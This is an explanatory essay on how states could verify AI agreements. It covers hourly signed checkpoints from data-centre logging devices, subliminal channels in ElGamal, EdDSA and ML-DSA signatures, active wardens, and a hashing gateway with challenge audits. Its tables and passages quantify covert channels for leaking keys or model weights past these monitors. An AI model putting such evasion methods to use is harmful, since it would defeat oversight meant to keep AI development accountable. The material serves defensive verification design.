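The remedy is to bring the cosigned checkpoint back and compare it with the device's own. The device signs a checkpoint, keeps a copy and sends the original out. The witnesses cosign what they receive, and the cosigned checkpoint returns to the data centre. There, a person or machine that the monitoring side trusts checks the cosignatures against public keys brought in beforehand, then compares the size and root hash with those in the device's copy.

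If the two match, the logs inside and outside are the same, at least up to noon. If the sizes match but the roots differ, the two signed checkpoints prove that somebody used the key for two logs. C2SP's *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing any checkpoint inconsistent with one it signed before, so the operator cannot pass off the second version as a correction. The comparison also works after the log has grown, because the device can look up its copy for the relevant hour.

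The host state now has to satisfy two audiences, one on site and one abroad, with the same ten witnesses. If it sends out the true log, it reveals the training job. If it sends the false one, the cosignatures it gets back won't match the true log. It can block the cosignatures from returning, but their absence would be visible on site, just as a missing checkpoint is visible abroad.

Returning a checkpoint with seven Ed25519 cosignatures takes 1,132 bytes, or about 26 kilobytes with the quantum-resistant signatures. The message can be smaller if the site and the monitoring side use different thresholds. If at most one of the ten witnesses is dishonest, three cosignatures are enough on site, provided the monitoring side requires nine. That cuts the return message to 604 bytes, but the log then stops when any two witnesses are unavailable.

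Someone still has to make the comparison, and a computer belonging to the host state is unsuitable because it could report a match every time. The logging device is a better choice if the monitoring side built it. It would be especially useful after a key theft, since it could detect a cosigned checkpoint that it had never signed. But it would have to send its alarm over the same network, and a thief with the key could keep sending normal-looking checkpoints in its place.

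An inspector can get round this by carrying the monitoring side's latest checkpoint into the country and comparing it with the device's copy. She does not need the cosignatures, because she knows where her checkpoint came from. If she visits every three months, a false log could last three months, but the state could not repair it before she arrived, because the witnesses and the monitoring side would already hold a signed checkpoint for every hour of it.

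The round trip only compares two logs, so it would miss made-up readings that the host state fed to the real device. DigiNotar's intruder similarly fed forgeries to a locked module.

### Fortress and the need for some other channel

The data centre is an extreme case of a problem that also affects messaging apps. Users might try to catch a dishonest server by comparing what it has shown them, but the server carries the messages they use to compare and can alter them. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol for this situation that needs no outside witnesses or public notice board.

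In each round, the server sends every user a signed digest of all users' public keys, along with whatever data everyone is supposed to agree on. Each user signs the digest and asks the server to forward it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. If the server shows Alice and Bob different digests, it cannot forge Bob's signature on Alice's version, so it must either forward Bob's conflicting digest to Alice, which proves its misconduct, or withhold it. If an expected message is missing or its signature is wrong, the user contacts a neighbour out of band, for example by meeting in person.

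Users are vulnerable when they lose their phones and need new keys. A server that distributes a false key for Alice can impersonate her to all her contacts and give her false keys for them. If one friend's confirmation were enough to accept a new key, someone with a single stolen key could vouch for a chain of false ones. In Fortress, Alice's contacts wait until more than half of her neighbours have confirmed the key, and Alice catches up through an out-of-band exchange with one contact. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that, unless somebody breaks the underlying cryptography, within a few rounds either all users agree or one of them has proof against the server that anyone can check.

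The proof rests on assumptions that fit a host state to very different degrees:

| Assumption in Fortress | With a host state in place of the server |
|---|---|
| Users start with one another's authentic keys | Realistic, because the monitoring side can record the device's key before installation |
| Users rarely change keys | Realistic, since a sealed device may keep its key for years |
| Everyone is online in every round | Fails whenever the state cuts the connection |
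| Nobody can intercept or impersonate an out-of-band contact | Fails for telephones and domestic networks, but may hold for a visit in person |
| The server has stolen the keys of at most one user in any neighbourhood, and that user's device still follows the protocol | Fails inside the country, where the state can give orders to everyone near the device |

The fifth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The logging devices in 20 data centres could sign one another's checkpoints, but all 20 would be under the same government. If that state found a way into one sealed device, it could probably open the others too, and signatures from a majority would then provide little assurance. Devices abroad would be more independent, but every message to them would cross the border that the state controls.

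Kucherenko and colleagues treat constant connectivity and the limit on stolen keys as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax. But even a perfected Fortress would handle a blocked message by using another channel, so against a state that blocks everything, it would need that channel in every round. The data centre would then need out-of-band contact every hour, so the original problem would remain.

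Their argument about new keys carries over better. They show that users who communicate only through the suspect server cannot replace a key safely, even if everybody started with the right ones, and that each replacement needs at least one out-of-band contact. A host state is at least as powerful as that server, so the same minimum applies to a logging device. The burden would be modest, since a technician sent by the monitoring side could install each new key in person if the host state let the technician in.

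## Seismic stations whose messages the host could read but not forge

A host state that admits a foreign technician and a sealed device worries that the device's hourly messages might contain something besides checkpoints. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same worry when they considered how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, because each would have had to accept the other's seismic stations on its soil to detect underground explosions.

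Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The station's owner had to be sure the data was genuine, because a host that had just tested a bomb would want to replace the recording with one that showed no explosion. The host had to be able to read everything before it left, because the station could otherwise be used for spying. Simmons called the solution "message authentication without secrecy", meaning that the host can read the whole message but cannot alter it.

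### Why the host needs a different key

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with a 48-bit message. The station adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the result and accepts the message only if the decrypted text ends in 16 zeros. A host without the key can do no better than send 64 random bits, which have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

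But the host also has to decrypt the message. In ordinary encryption the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that could read the messages could also forge them. The owner would have to withhold each key until its message had arrived, and until then the host would have to trust that the message contained only seismic data. With public-key cryptography, the station keeps a secret encryption key and the host gets the decryption key in advance, so the host can read each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one.

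A digital signature also guards against forgery but leaves the text unencrypted. By 1996, when the test-ban treaty opened for signature, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* had recommended authentication at all critical monitoring stations.

### One hidden bit

The host checks a cipher by decrypting it and comparing the result with the expected message. Simmons saw that two different ciphers could decrypt to the same message. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either. The station uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host reads "no tremor" either way. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, encrypts "no tremor" with each and sees which result matches the cipher the station sent.

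Simmons called this a subliminal channel, a message hidden inside a signature or another field that looks innocent. In this example, the hidden bit doubles the number of valid ciphers, which raises a random forgery's chance of passing to 1 in 32,768.

A few hidden bits can matter a great deal. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a plan the United States was considering in 1978, which would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

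There are doubts about this story. The cryptology writer Klaus Schmeh, on ScienceBlogs in 2018, described a scheme in which the Soviets would have built the cryptographic module for each launch site and could have made it leak its location. The National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent. Schmeh could not work out the trick from Simmons's account, which Simmons wrote some 20 years later and illustrated from notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers objected that the SALT II arms treaty did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX. Some of the history may therefore be wrong, but such errors would not affect the mathematics.

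### A hidden number in an ElGamal signature

Digital signatures have room for much longer hidden messages. In the ElGamal scheme, the station and everyone else know a prime *p* and a number *w* whose powers produce every value from 1 to *p* − 1. The station has a secret key *u* and publishes *k* = *w*^*u* mod *p*. To sign a message *m*, it picks a random number *r* that has no factor in common with *p* − 1, computes *x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*, and finds the *y* that satisfies

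*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by testing whether

*k*^*x* · *x*^*y* = *w*^*m* (mod *p*)

The numbers *m*, *x* and *y* are each about as long as *p*. One third of their combined length carries the message, and another third protects it against forgery. The last third comes from the random choice of *r* and is useless to an ordinary receiver. Simmons had the station use the hidden message as *r*, so a receiver who knows *u* can recover it by solving the signing equation.

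Take *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, so that *k* = 8. The station is to report the reading 9 and secretly send the number 7.

1. The station computes *x* = 5^7 mod 23 = 17.
2. It computes *ux* = 6 × 17 = 102, which leaves 14 when divided by 22. It then solves 9 = 14 + 7*y* (mod 22) and gets *y* = 15.
3. The host receives the reading 9 with the signature (17, 15). It finds that 8^17 · 17^15 and 5^9 both leave 11 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid.
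4. The receiver computes (9 − 14) ÷ 15 (mod 22). Dividing by 15 is the same as multiplying by 3 here, because 15 × 3 = 45 leaves 1. The result is 7.

To send 3 instead, the station would have used the signature (10, 5), which is also valid for the reading 9. With a prime hundreds of digits long, as in real use, the host cannot recover *r* and has no reason to suspect either signature.

The hidden number must have no factor in common with 22, which leaves only ten possible values, or just over three bits. With large primes, the receiver cannot feasibly recover some of the hidden numbers. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) adds that the receiver has to know the secret key and could therefore forge the sender's signature undetectably. The channels in DSA, a later American standard, can avoid each of these difficulties, but not all of them at once.

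If the monitoring side built the logging device, it may have kept a copy of the signing key, so a host state accused on the basis of a checkpoint could reply that the accuser forged it. Having the device generate its own key would help only if the device were not rigged. A rigged device could use an *r* that the monitoring side can predict, and the monitoring side could then usually calculate the key from a single signature.

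### The host as an active warden

Simmons had illustrated the problem with two prisoners who exchange authenticated messages in view of a warden. The warden could read the messages and forge new ones but could not remove what was hidden in the genuine ones. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed an active warden, who helps produce the message, and suggested that the host country play that role in treaty verification. Newer designs give the same role to an optical gateway at the edge of an AI data centre.

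In Desmedt's signature protocol, the station first commits to a random number by sending the host an encrypted version that the station cannot later change. The host replies with its own random number. The station multiplies the two, signs with the product, and opens its commitment so that the host can check the calculation.

The same idea works in the small ElGamal example. The station wants to send 7, so it commits to 5^7 mod 23 = 17. The host then sends the number 8, and the station has to sign with *r* = 7 + 8 = 15. The host computes 5^8 mod 23 = 16, multiplies it by 17 and gets 19 (mod 23), so it forwards the signature only if *x* is 19. The receiver recovers 15 but cannot recover 7 without the host's number. The host never learns *r*, which would let it calculate the signing key.

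Desmedt also designed a more practical system that uses no lasting signature. The station convinces the receiver by answering random questions, and the host multiplies the answers by random numbers on the way. But the message loses its validity once the receiver has checked it, so the receiver has nothing to show a third party. That would be a serious drawback for a data centre, where two conflicting checkpoints prove cheating only because their signatures stay valid.

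Even with an active warden, the station can send one bit by refusing to answer or by giving a wrong answer. The host then has to stop the exchange, and the receiver notices. Desmedt did not count this as a subliminal bit, because the warden sees it too and can punish the sender. The receiver also cannot tell whether the station or the host caused the stop.

On an hourly schedule, however, the timing of a gap can also carry information. A 30-day month has 720 hourly checkpoints, so the position of one missing checkpoint can convey 9.5 bits, almost enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The host would see the gap but not know what it meant.

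The monitoring side can also hide messages in the random number it sends the logging device to ensure that the next checkpoint is fresh. The number could, for example, encode which secret the device should leak. Desmedt's remedy is for the host to commit to a random string before the number arrives, combine the two bit by bit and pass the result to the device. The host then reveals its string so that the monitoring side can still check that the device signed the right value.

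### How much a checkpoint could hide

For a host state, the worst case is a dishonest logging device whose signing key the monitoring side knows. Each hourly checkpoint then has room for the following:

| Where the device hides data | Hidden bits if the host checks nothing | Rule that removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lines | No fixed limit | Allow none |
| Log size | 10, if the device can add up to 1,023 filler entries | Fix the number of entries per hour |
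| Root hash | 256 | Host recomputes the root and contributes a random number |
| Timestamp | 63 | Require the exact hour |
| Ed25519 signature | About 252 | Choose the randomness jointly, or use unique signatures |
| ML-DSA-44 signature, instead of Ed25519 | At most 18,432 | Choose the randomness jointly, including for failed attempts |
| Moment of sending | About 22, to the nearest millisecond | Host forwards the message at a fixed time |

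The signature is the largest required field in a checkpoint. Ed25519 belongs to the same family as the Schnorr signatures in CoSi and uses a secret number with about 2^252 possible values. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* measured how much data this family of signatures can leak. One of its three scenarios, the export of signed sensor data, closely resembles the data centre's situation. Hartl (2018), in *Subliminal channels in high-speed signatures*, notes that people have known about such channels since the 1980s and have tolerated them.

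Quantum-resistant signatures make the problem much larger. *Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes* (Galteland and Gjøsteen, 2019) looks for such channels in the schemes submitted for an American standard. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) applies that paper's observation to the scheme that became ML-DSA, and shows how a receiver with the secret key can recover the random values behind a signature. ML-DSA-44 uses 1,024 of these values, each 18 bits long, so a signature can hide at most 2,304 bytes, about 73 times as much as Ed25519.

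Hourly checkpoints could leak about 20 megabytes a year. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about 50,000 years to leak. But two Ed25519 signatures could leak a 256-bit encryption key, and a single ML-DSA-44 signature could hold 72 such keys. Passwords, keys and the locations of other facilities are therefore a greater concern for a host than its models.

Timestamps leave less room for a hidden message. A basic checkpoint has no timestamp, but *Transparency Log Checkpoints* now recommends that logs sign in the ML-DSA-44 cosignature format, which includes the time in seconds. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows verifiers to reject future dates but sets no rule for old ones, so a device could use almost any past time. If the host required only that the time fall within the current hour, the device could still choose among 3,600 values, which is just under 12 bits.

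The text format also leaves room for hidden data. Checkpoints may include extension lines with arbitrary contents, although the specification discourages them because monitors cannot audit them. The specification also requires clients to ignore signatures they do not recognise, so a device could add a line that looks like another signature and fill it with stolen data. The encoded root hash has two spare bits, because its 43 printable characters can hold 258 bits and a hash has only 256. The host can prevent all of this by rebuilding the text from the log size, root hash, timestamp and signature instead of forwarding the device's version.

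### Steering the root hash

A root hash looks random, so a device could send 32 bytes of encrypted text in its place. A host with its own copy of the entries would discover this by recomputing the root. But if one entry contains a random field, the device can keep changing that field until the root begins with the bits to be hidden. The host would not discover this, because the root is genuine. Hiding *t* bits takes about 2^*t* tries.

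For a log with a year of hourly entries, one try takes at most 15 hashes. A small processor that computes a million hashes per second could make about 240 million tries in an hour, enough to hide 27 bits. A machine a million times faster would add only 20 more bits.

Removing the random field does not solve this, because measurements contain noise. If an entry lists ten power readings and the last digit of each is unreliable, the device can choose among ten billion plausible versions of the entry, which gives it 33 bits of choice. Coarser rounding would reduce that choice but also make the log less useful.

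Desmedt's joint randomness suggests a better remedy. The device shows the host the finished readings, and the host then supplies a random 32-byte number that the device must include in the entry. The device can no longer predict the root, so it cannot steer it. This does not let the host falsify the readings, because that would require two entries with the same hash. If the number does not arrive within, say, a minute, the device should record the failure and continue without it. Otherwise, the host could keep an incriminating entry out of the log by withholding the number.

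The random number also protects the host, because the monitoring side can't test guesses about an entry as long as the number stays in the country. Without it, if an entry could say only "idle" or "busy", the monitoring side could hash both words and see which one fitted the latest consistency proof.

### Why deterministic signing does not satisfy the host

Ed25519 may seem to solve the signature problem already, because its standard tells the signer to compute the secret number from the key and the message instead of choosing it at random. Bitslog's *Deterministic Signatures, Subliminal channels and Hardware wallets* (2014) gives a good reason for signing this way. Schemes such as ECDSA need a fresh random number for every signature, and small devices such as smartcards have trouble producing one securely.

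This rule protects an honest signer from a bad random number generator. But the host cannot tell whether the device followed it, because repeating the calculation requires the secret key. Asking the device to sign the same checkpoint twice would not help either, because a dishonest device could encrypt its hidden message in a way that depends only on the log size and so produce the same signature both times. A host with the secret key could check everything, but it could also forge checkpoints, as in Simmons's case of the single shared key.

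The host needs a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. If the signature verifies, the host knows that the device could not have produced a different valid one for that message. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) explains that such signatures resist tampered signing software that always produces valid signatures, because they leave no variation in which to hide a message. BLS, which Syta and colleagues considered for CoSi, and a simple form of the older RSA scheme both have this property.

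A large quantum computer could break both. The TrustFabric team, which has added ML-DSA to its log software Tessera, warns that witnesses become useless once an attacker can forge their signatures. The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades would therefore have to choose between a scheme that leaves no room for hidden messages and one that resists quantum computers but leaves up to 2,304 bytes for them.

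Joint randomness can stop a device from hiding data in its signatures, but it requires extra messages between the device and the host. *True2F* (2018) describes a modern version for the small tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token and a firewall agree on a random number, the token signs, and the firewall uses the finished signature to check that the token used that number. The result is an ordinary ECDSA signature, so the recipient needs no new software. Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one, so the token could still hide one bit in its choice between the two. The firewall can remove that bit by making the choice itself.

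It is less certain how well this carries over to other signature schemes. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* concludes that no countermeasure designed for other schemes sufficiently protects network protocols that use EdDSA. That may matter less for a device that signs once an hour and has time to exchange several messages with a warden. ML-DSA is harder because the signer discards about three attempts on average before it gets a usable signature. A dishonest device could falsely claim that an attempt had failed and retry until it got a signature that encoded hidden data, so the host would have to check the failed attempts too.

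### What the host can demand

Arms-control researchers have already designed equipment that gives the host a review. In the Red Box, which Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) developed for monitoring warheads, the equipment signs the data before the host sees it. The host then reviews the data and forwards it to the monitoring party. The same order would suit a checkpoint, and before letting one leave, a host state could reasonably demand:

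- a full copy of the log, so that it can recompute the root;
- a fixed text format, a fixed number of entries and a timestamp exactly on the hour;
- unique signatures, or a part in choosing the randomness;
- a part in generating the device's key, since a specially chosen public key can also hide a message;
- the right to send the checkpoint from its own transmitter at a fixed minute, so that the device cannot signal through small delays or changes in the radio wave.

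The host could not reasonably demand the signing key or the right to edit the message. It also doesn't need days to decide, because a computer can apply all these rules in seconds. A ten-minute limit would leave time for another attempt and still prevent the host from using the review as an excuse for delay.

The agreement should also say what happens when a checkpoint fails the review. Desmedt suggests the warden can require the sender to sign every message in the exchange, so that the warden can later prove an attempt to cheat. A host that rejected the noon checkpoint would then have to produce the signed messages that broke the rules. If it could not, the monitoring side could treat the checkpoint as blocked. But if the device had stopped answering, an honest host would have no signed messages to produce.

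## A gateway that sends only hashes out of an AI data centre

As of early December 2026, no agreement requires any state to let checkpoints out of an AI data centre. The United States and China have come closest, with a planned dialogue on AI. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but Washington had issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

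Researchers have got further. In November the Safe AI Forum published a paper, with authors from China and several other countries, on US-Chinese cooperation on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff.

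None of this is ready for use. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow them to reopen.

### The path of a packet

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that closely resembles the logging device that sends hourly checkpoints. The gateway hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, and the monitoring side receives only the hashes. The operator, which in the worst case does whatever the host state tells it, keeps the traffic and must produce it when challenged.

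Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to answer customers' questions but not to train new models. The gateway cannot stop the operator from training one secretly, but the model would have to leave the building to be of much use elsewhere, and the gateway hashes everything that leaves.

The gateway covers every link to the outside, just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. An outgoing packet goes through four stages:

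1. A warden overwrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely. The choice of port number alone could otherwise carry about 15 hidden bits per connection.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the gaps between them.
3. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets, and the packets continue to the customer.
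4. The hash passes through a re-timing stage of its own and travels to the monitoring side over a dedicated fibre.

The warden must write unpredictable numbers into the headers, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. The two sides choose the numbers jointly, as Desmedt proposed for seismic stations, but their generators prepare them in bulk to avoid delaying packets.

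### Splitters in place of a trusted chip

The hash processor sees the operator's traffic unencrypted, and the monitoring side depends on its output, so ideally both sides would trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues doubt that rival states could agree on one. They cite a survey of chip verification which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter a chip during manufacture in ways that nobody can patch later.

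The design instead lets each side bring its own processors and watch the other's, using passive optical splitters. These glass components divide the light in one fibre between two others, one carrying the hashes to the monitoring side and the other carrying an identical copy to the operator. A splitter has no processor or software to tamper with. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the operator from interfering with the monitoring side's fibre.

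The operator has the original traffic and knows the hash function, so it can compute every hash and compare it with what the hash processor sends. If the processor sent a stolen password in place of a hash, it would not match the operator's result. The processor could still send signals by varying the timing or the light itself, so the operator controls the re-timing stage that sends the hashes on. The operator could alter the hashes at this stage, so a second splitter returns a copy of the final output to the hash processor for comparison.

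| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Monitoring side | Operator recomputes every hash |
| Re-timing stage for the hashes | Operator | Hash processor compares the output with what it sent |
| Random number generators | Each side relies on its own | Each generator commits before seeing the other's number |
| Warden for packet headers | Neither has to | Both compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
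| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both can inspect them |

Both sides still have to trust the parts in the last row, but a piece of glass is much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors. They also have to guard the building, since the gateway is useless if the operator has another way to send data out.

### What 3,200 challenges can establish

The monitoring side picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them. The operator then sends the original traffic to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and hashes the result without showing the monitoring side the contents.

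Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. Two customers' prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers. If the facility reproduces the same 150 packets, the data centre did that work. After enough successful checks, the monitoring side can be fairly confident that the chips had no time left for a large secret job.

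If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random challenges hit at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 challenges, the monitoring side has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of the records, whatever the size of the data centre.

However, the amount an operator could hide in that 0.1% depends on the data centre's total traffic. As an upper limit, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI, would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. A one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of that. If the operator sent the model out in falsified packets, 3,200 challenges spread over the year would have about one chance in 400 of hitting any of them. A 96% chance would take around four million challenges. The estimate assumes a very wasteful 200 bytes per token, and a stolen model would be easier to find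 in more compact traffic. Still, the agreement should base the number of challenges on the smallest leak that matters, because a percentage of traffic can cover several whole models.

The operator would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives to keep a year of this traffic, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### What could still get past the gateway

In the seismic stations, the host worried that the foreign device was hiding messages. Here the monitoring side has a similar worry about the operator, which could hide the results of a secret job in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still get through:

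| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window | Fix the number of packets per connection |
| Small variations in the model's answers | 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs | Make reruns exactly reproducible, or add noise |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

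The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the warden would also have to put the packets in a fixed order.

The most serious gap is the variation in the answers. When the secure facility reruns a computation, tiny rounding differences can make it choose a different token, so it has to tolerate some mismatches. An operator can use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, the hidden data would leave at 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, inside answers that pass every check. This assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, so an operator that logged those details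 could remove most of the tolerance.

Some secret jobs need to send out only a few bits, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and no limit on traffic can reliably prevent that. The monitoring side would have to detect the computation itself. Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by recording the current a GPU drew for 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds. But if an operator secretly ran training while the detector was learning, the detector could later miss hidden training.

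Nobody has yet tested the gateway as hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built wardens that work at such speeds, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's related pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

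### From the machine room to the border

The fibre to the monitoring side starts in the host state, and the gateway paper does not describe how the hashes cross the border. Getting them across creates two problems.

The volume of hashes is the easier problem. With one hash per packet, the 100,000-GPU data centre would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year, or about 23 terabytes an hour. A high-capacity cable could carry that, but it is too much for a diplomat's suitcase. The device could instead build a Merkle tree from each hour's hashes and write only the root into the log. A 208-byte checkpoint would then commit the operator to all 720 billion hashes from that hour. To answer a challenge, the operator would show the secure facility the traffic and an inclusion proof of at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The monitoring side would choose its challenges after receiving the checkpoint, and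 could determine all 3,200 positions to be challenged by sending one 32-byte random number into the country.

This saving would leave the monitoring side without the individual hashes, so the operator could destroy both the traffic and the hashes and blame a storage failure. The agreement would have to treat missing records as a failed challenge.

The other problem is authentication. Bare hashes are enough as long as the monitoring side can watch the whole fibre. Beyond the part it can watch, the host state could cut the fibre and feed in hashes of invented traffic. The second splitter would not detect this, because it compares the signals before they reach the cut. The device therefore has to sign what it sends. Signing brings back the subliminal channels that bare hashes avoided, so the host would again need unique signatures or a part in choosing the randomness.

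Even then, the host state could leave the fibre cut. Baker and colleagues propose several arrangements that would change what has to leave the data centre or what the host state would lose by blocking it.

They suggest that monitoring devices could often stay disconnected from the internet, so that the devices cannot easily leak data or receive commands to sabotage the chips. Computers that both sides have secured would analyse the readings, either on site or elsewhere. The monitoring side would supply and guard these computers, while the operator would restrict what left the room, search people on their way out and perhaps install metal shielding to block radio signals. If the analysis took place inside the country, the result might be just "pass" or "fail". That would fit through any channel, but the host state could block it as easily as a checkpoint, and the monitoring side would also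 need proof that the right computer had sent it.

Another arrangement would penalise the host state for blocking the records. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that slow themselves down unless the monitoring side periodically sends signed confirmation that their records are in order. If the host held back the records, the confirmations would stop and its chips would slow down. But this requires chips that the host cannot tamper with, which remains a major technical challenge, and it gives a foreign power the means to disable the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In a milder version, the host's own chips would issue the confirmations, and the monitoring side could see them but not refuse them.

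*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explores using network equipment differently, to limit data rates so that the chips could do only certain kinds of work. The limit could stay in force while the line abroad was down, but nobody abroad could confirm that it had. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, proposes "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic, much as the gateway does. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

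People can also carry evidence out when the network is blocked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends whistleblower programmes as an additional check, and Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and the monitoring side, to make it harder for a government to silence the employees. The effectiveness of these measures is uncertain because it depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

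If the checkpoints stop, the monitoring side also has to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. They add that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so the monitoring side would not have to prove what the missing records contained.

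### Why a host might refuse even hashes

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this history to argue that each increase in assurance about AI may expose valuable secrets.

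Even routine reports can be revealing when there are many of them. A series might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. The host state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from reports its rival has stored. It may therefore restrict access, which leaves the rival less certain and gives the rival's politicians a reason to demand more access. Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach in this way.

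This objection applies to the gateway. Its hashes conceal the traffic, but if the device hashes packets in groups of a fixed size, the number of hashes per second shows how busy the data centre is. The log size in a checkpoint would reveal the same thing, unless the log grew by exactly one entry an hour, as it would with the hourly trees. The monitoring side might also guess the contents of short messages. If a hash covers a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, anyone can hash the whole vocabulary and find the matching token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could recover plausible text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing 100 packets together.

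Designers reply that disclosures can be kept narrow. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few claims for outsiders to check, such as that a set of chips is doing no training, and withhold everything else, including model weights and customer data. The gateway strengthens this reply because the operator can see every bit sent down the fibre.

Daley's similar requirement, "filterability", is that the inspected party can check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. With splitters, the operator can see what the monitoring side received over the fibre, but not how long it keeps the data or what it combines them with. Daley thinks it unproven that any monitoring of AI chips could meet this standard against a state, and accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

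The objection is much weaker against a checkpoint than against the later challenges, which bring the operator's actual traffic into a room full of the monitoring side's equipment. If the format and schedule are fixed and the host contributes to the randomness, a foreign analyst can learn little from an hourly checkpoint except that the device is running. A host state could have good security reasons to argue over the secure facility, but it would struggle to find one for withholding a 208-byte checkpoint.

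Daley also wants evidence to arrive while a prohibited training run is still under way, because a warning is too late once someone has copied the finished model. A route that takes three months could therefore preserve the evidence but deliver it too late for the monitoring side to act.

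## The test-ban network and the Russian stations that went silent in 2019

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna continuously receives data from monitoring stations worldwide and wants nearly all of it within five minutes. Simmons had designed for a foreign station on the soil of a suspicious host, but in the network that was built, the host runs the station. In August 2019, five of the seven Russian stations that test the air for radioactivity stopped sending data in the days after an explosion at a Russian missile range.

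### How the data reaches Vienna

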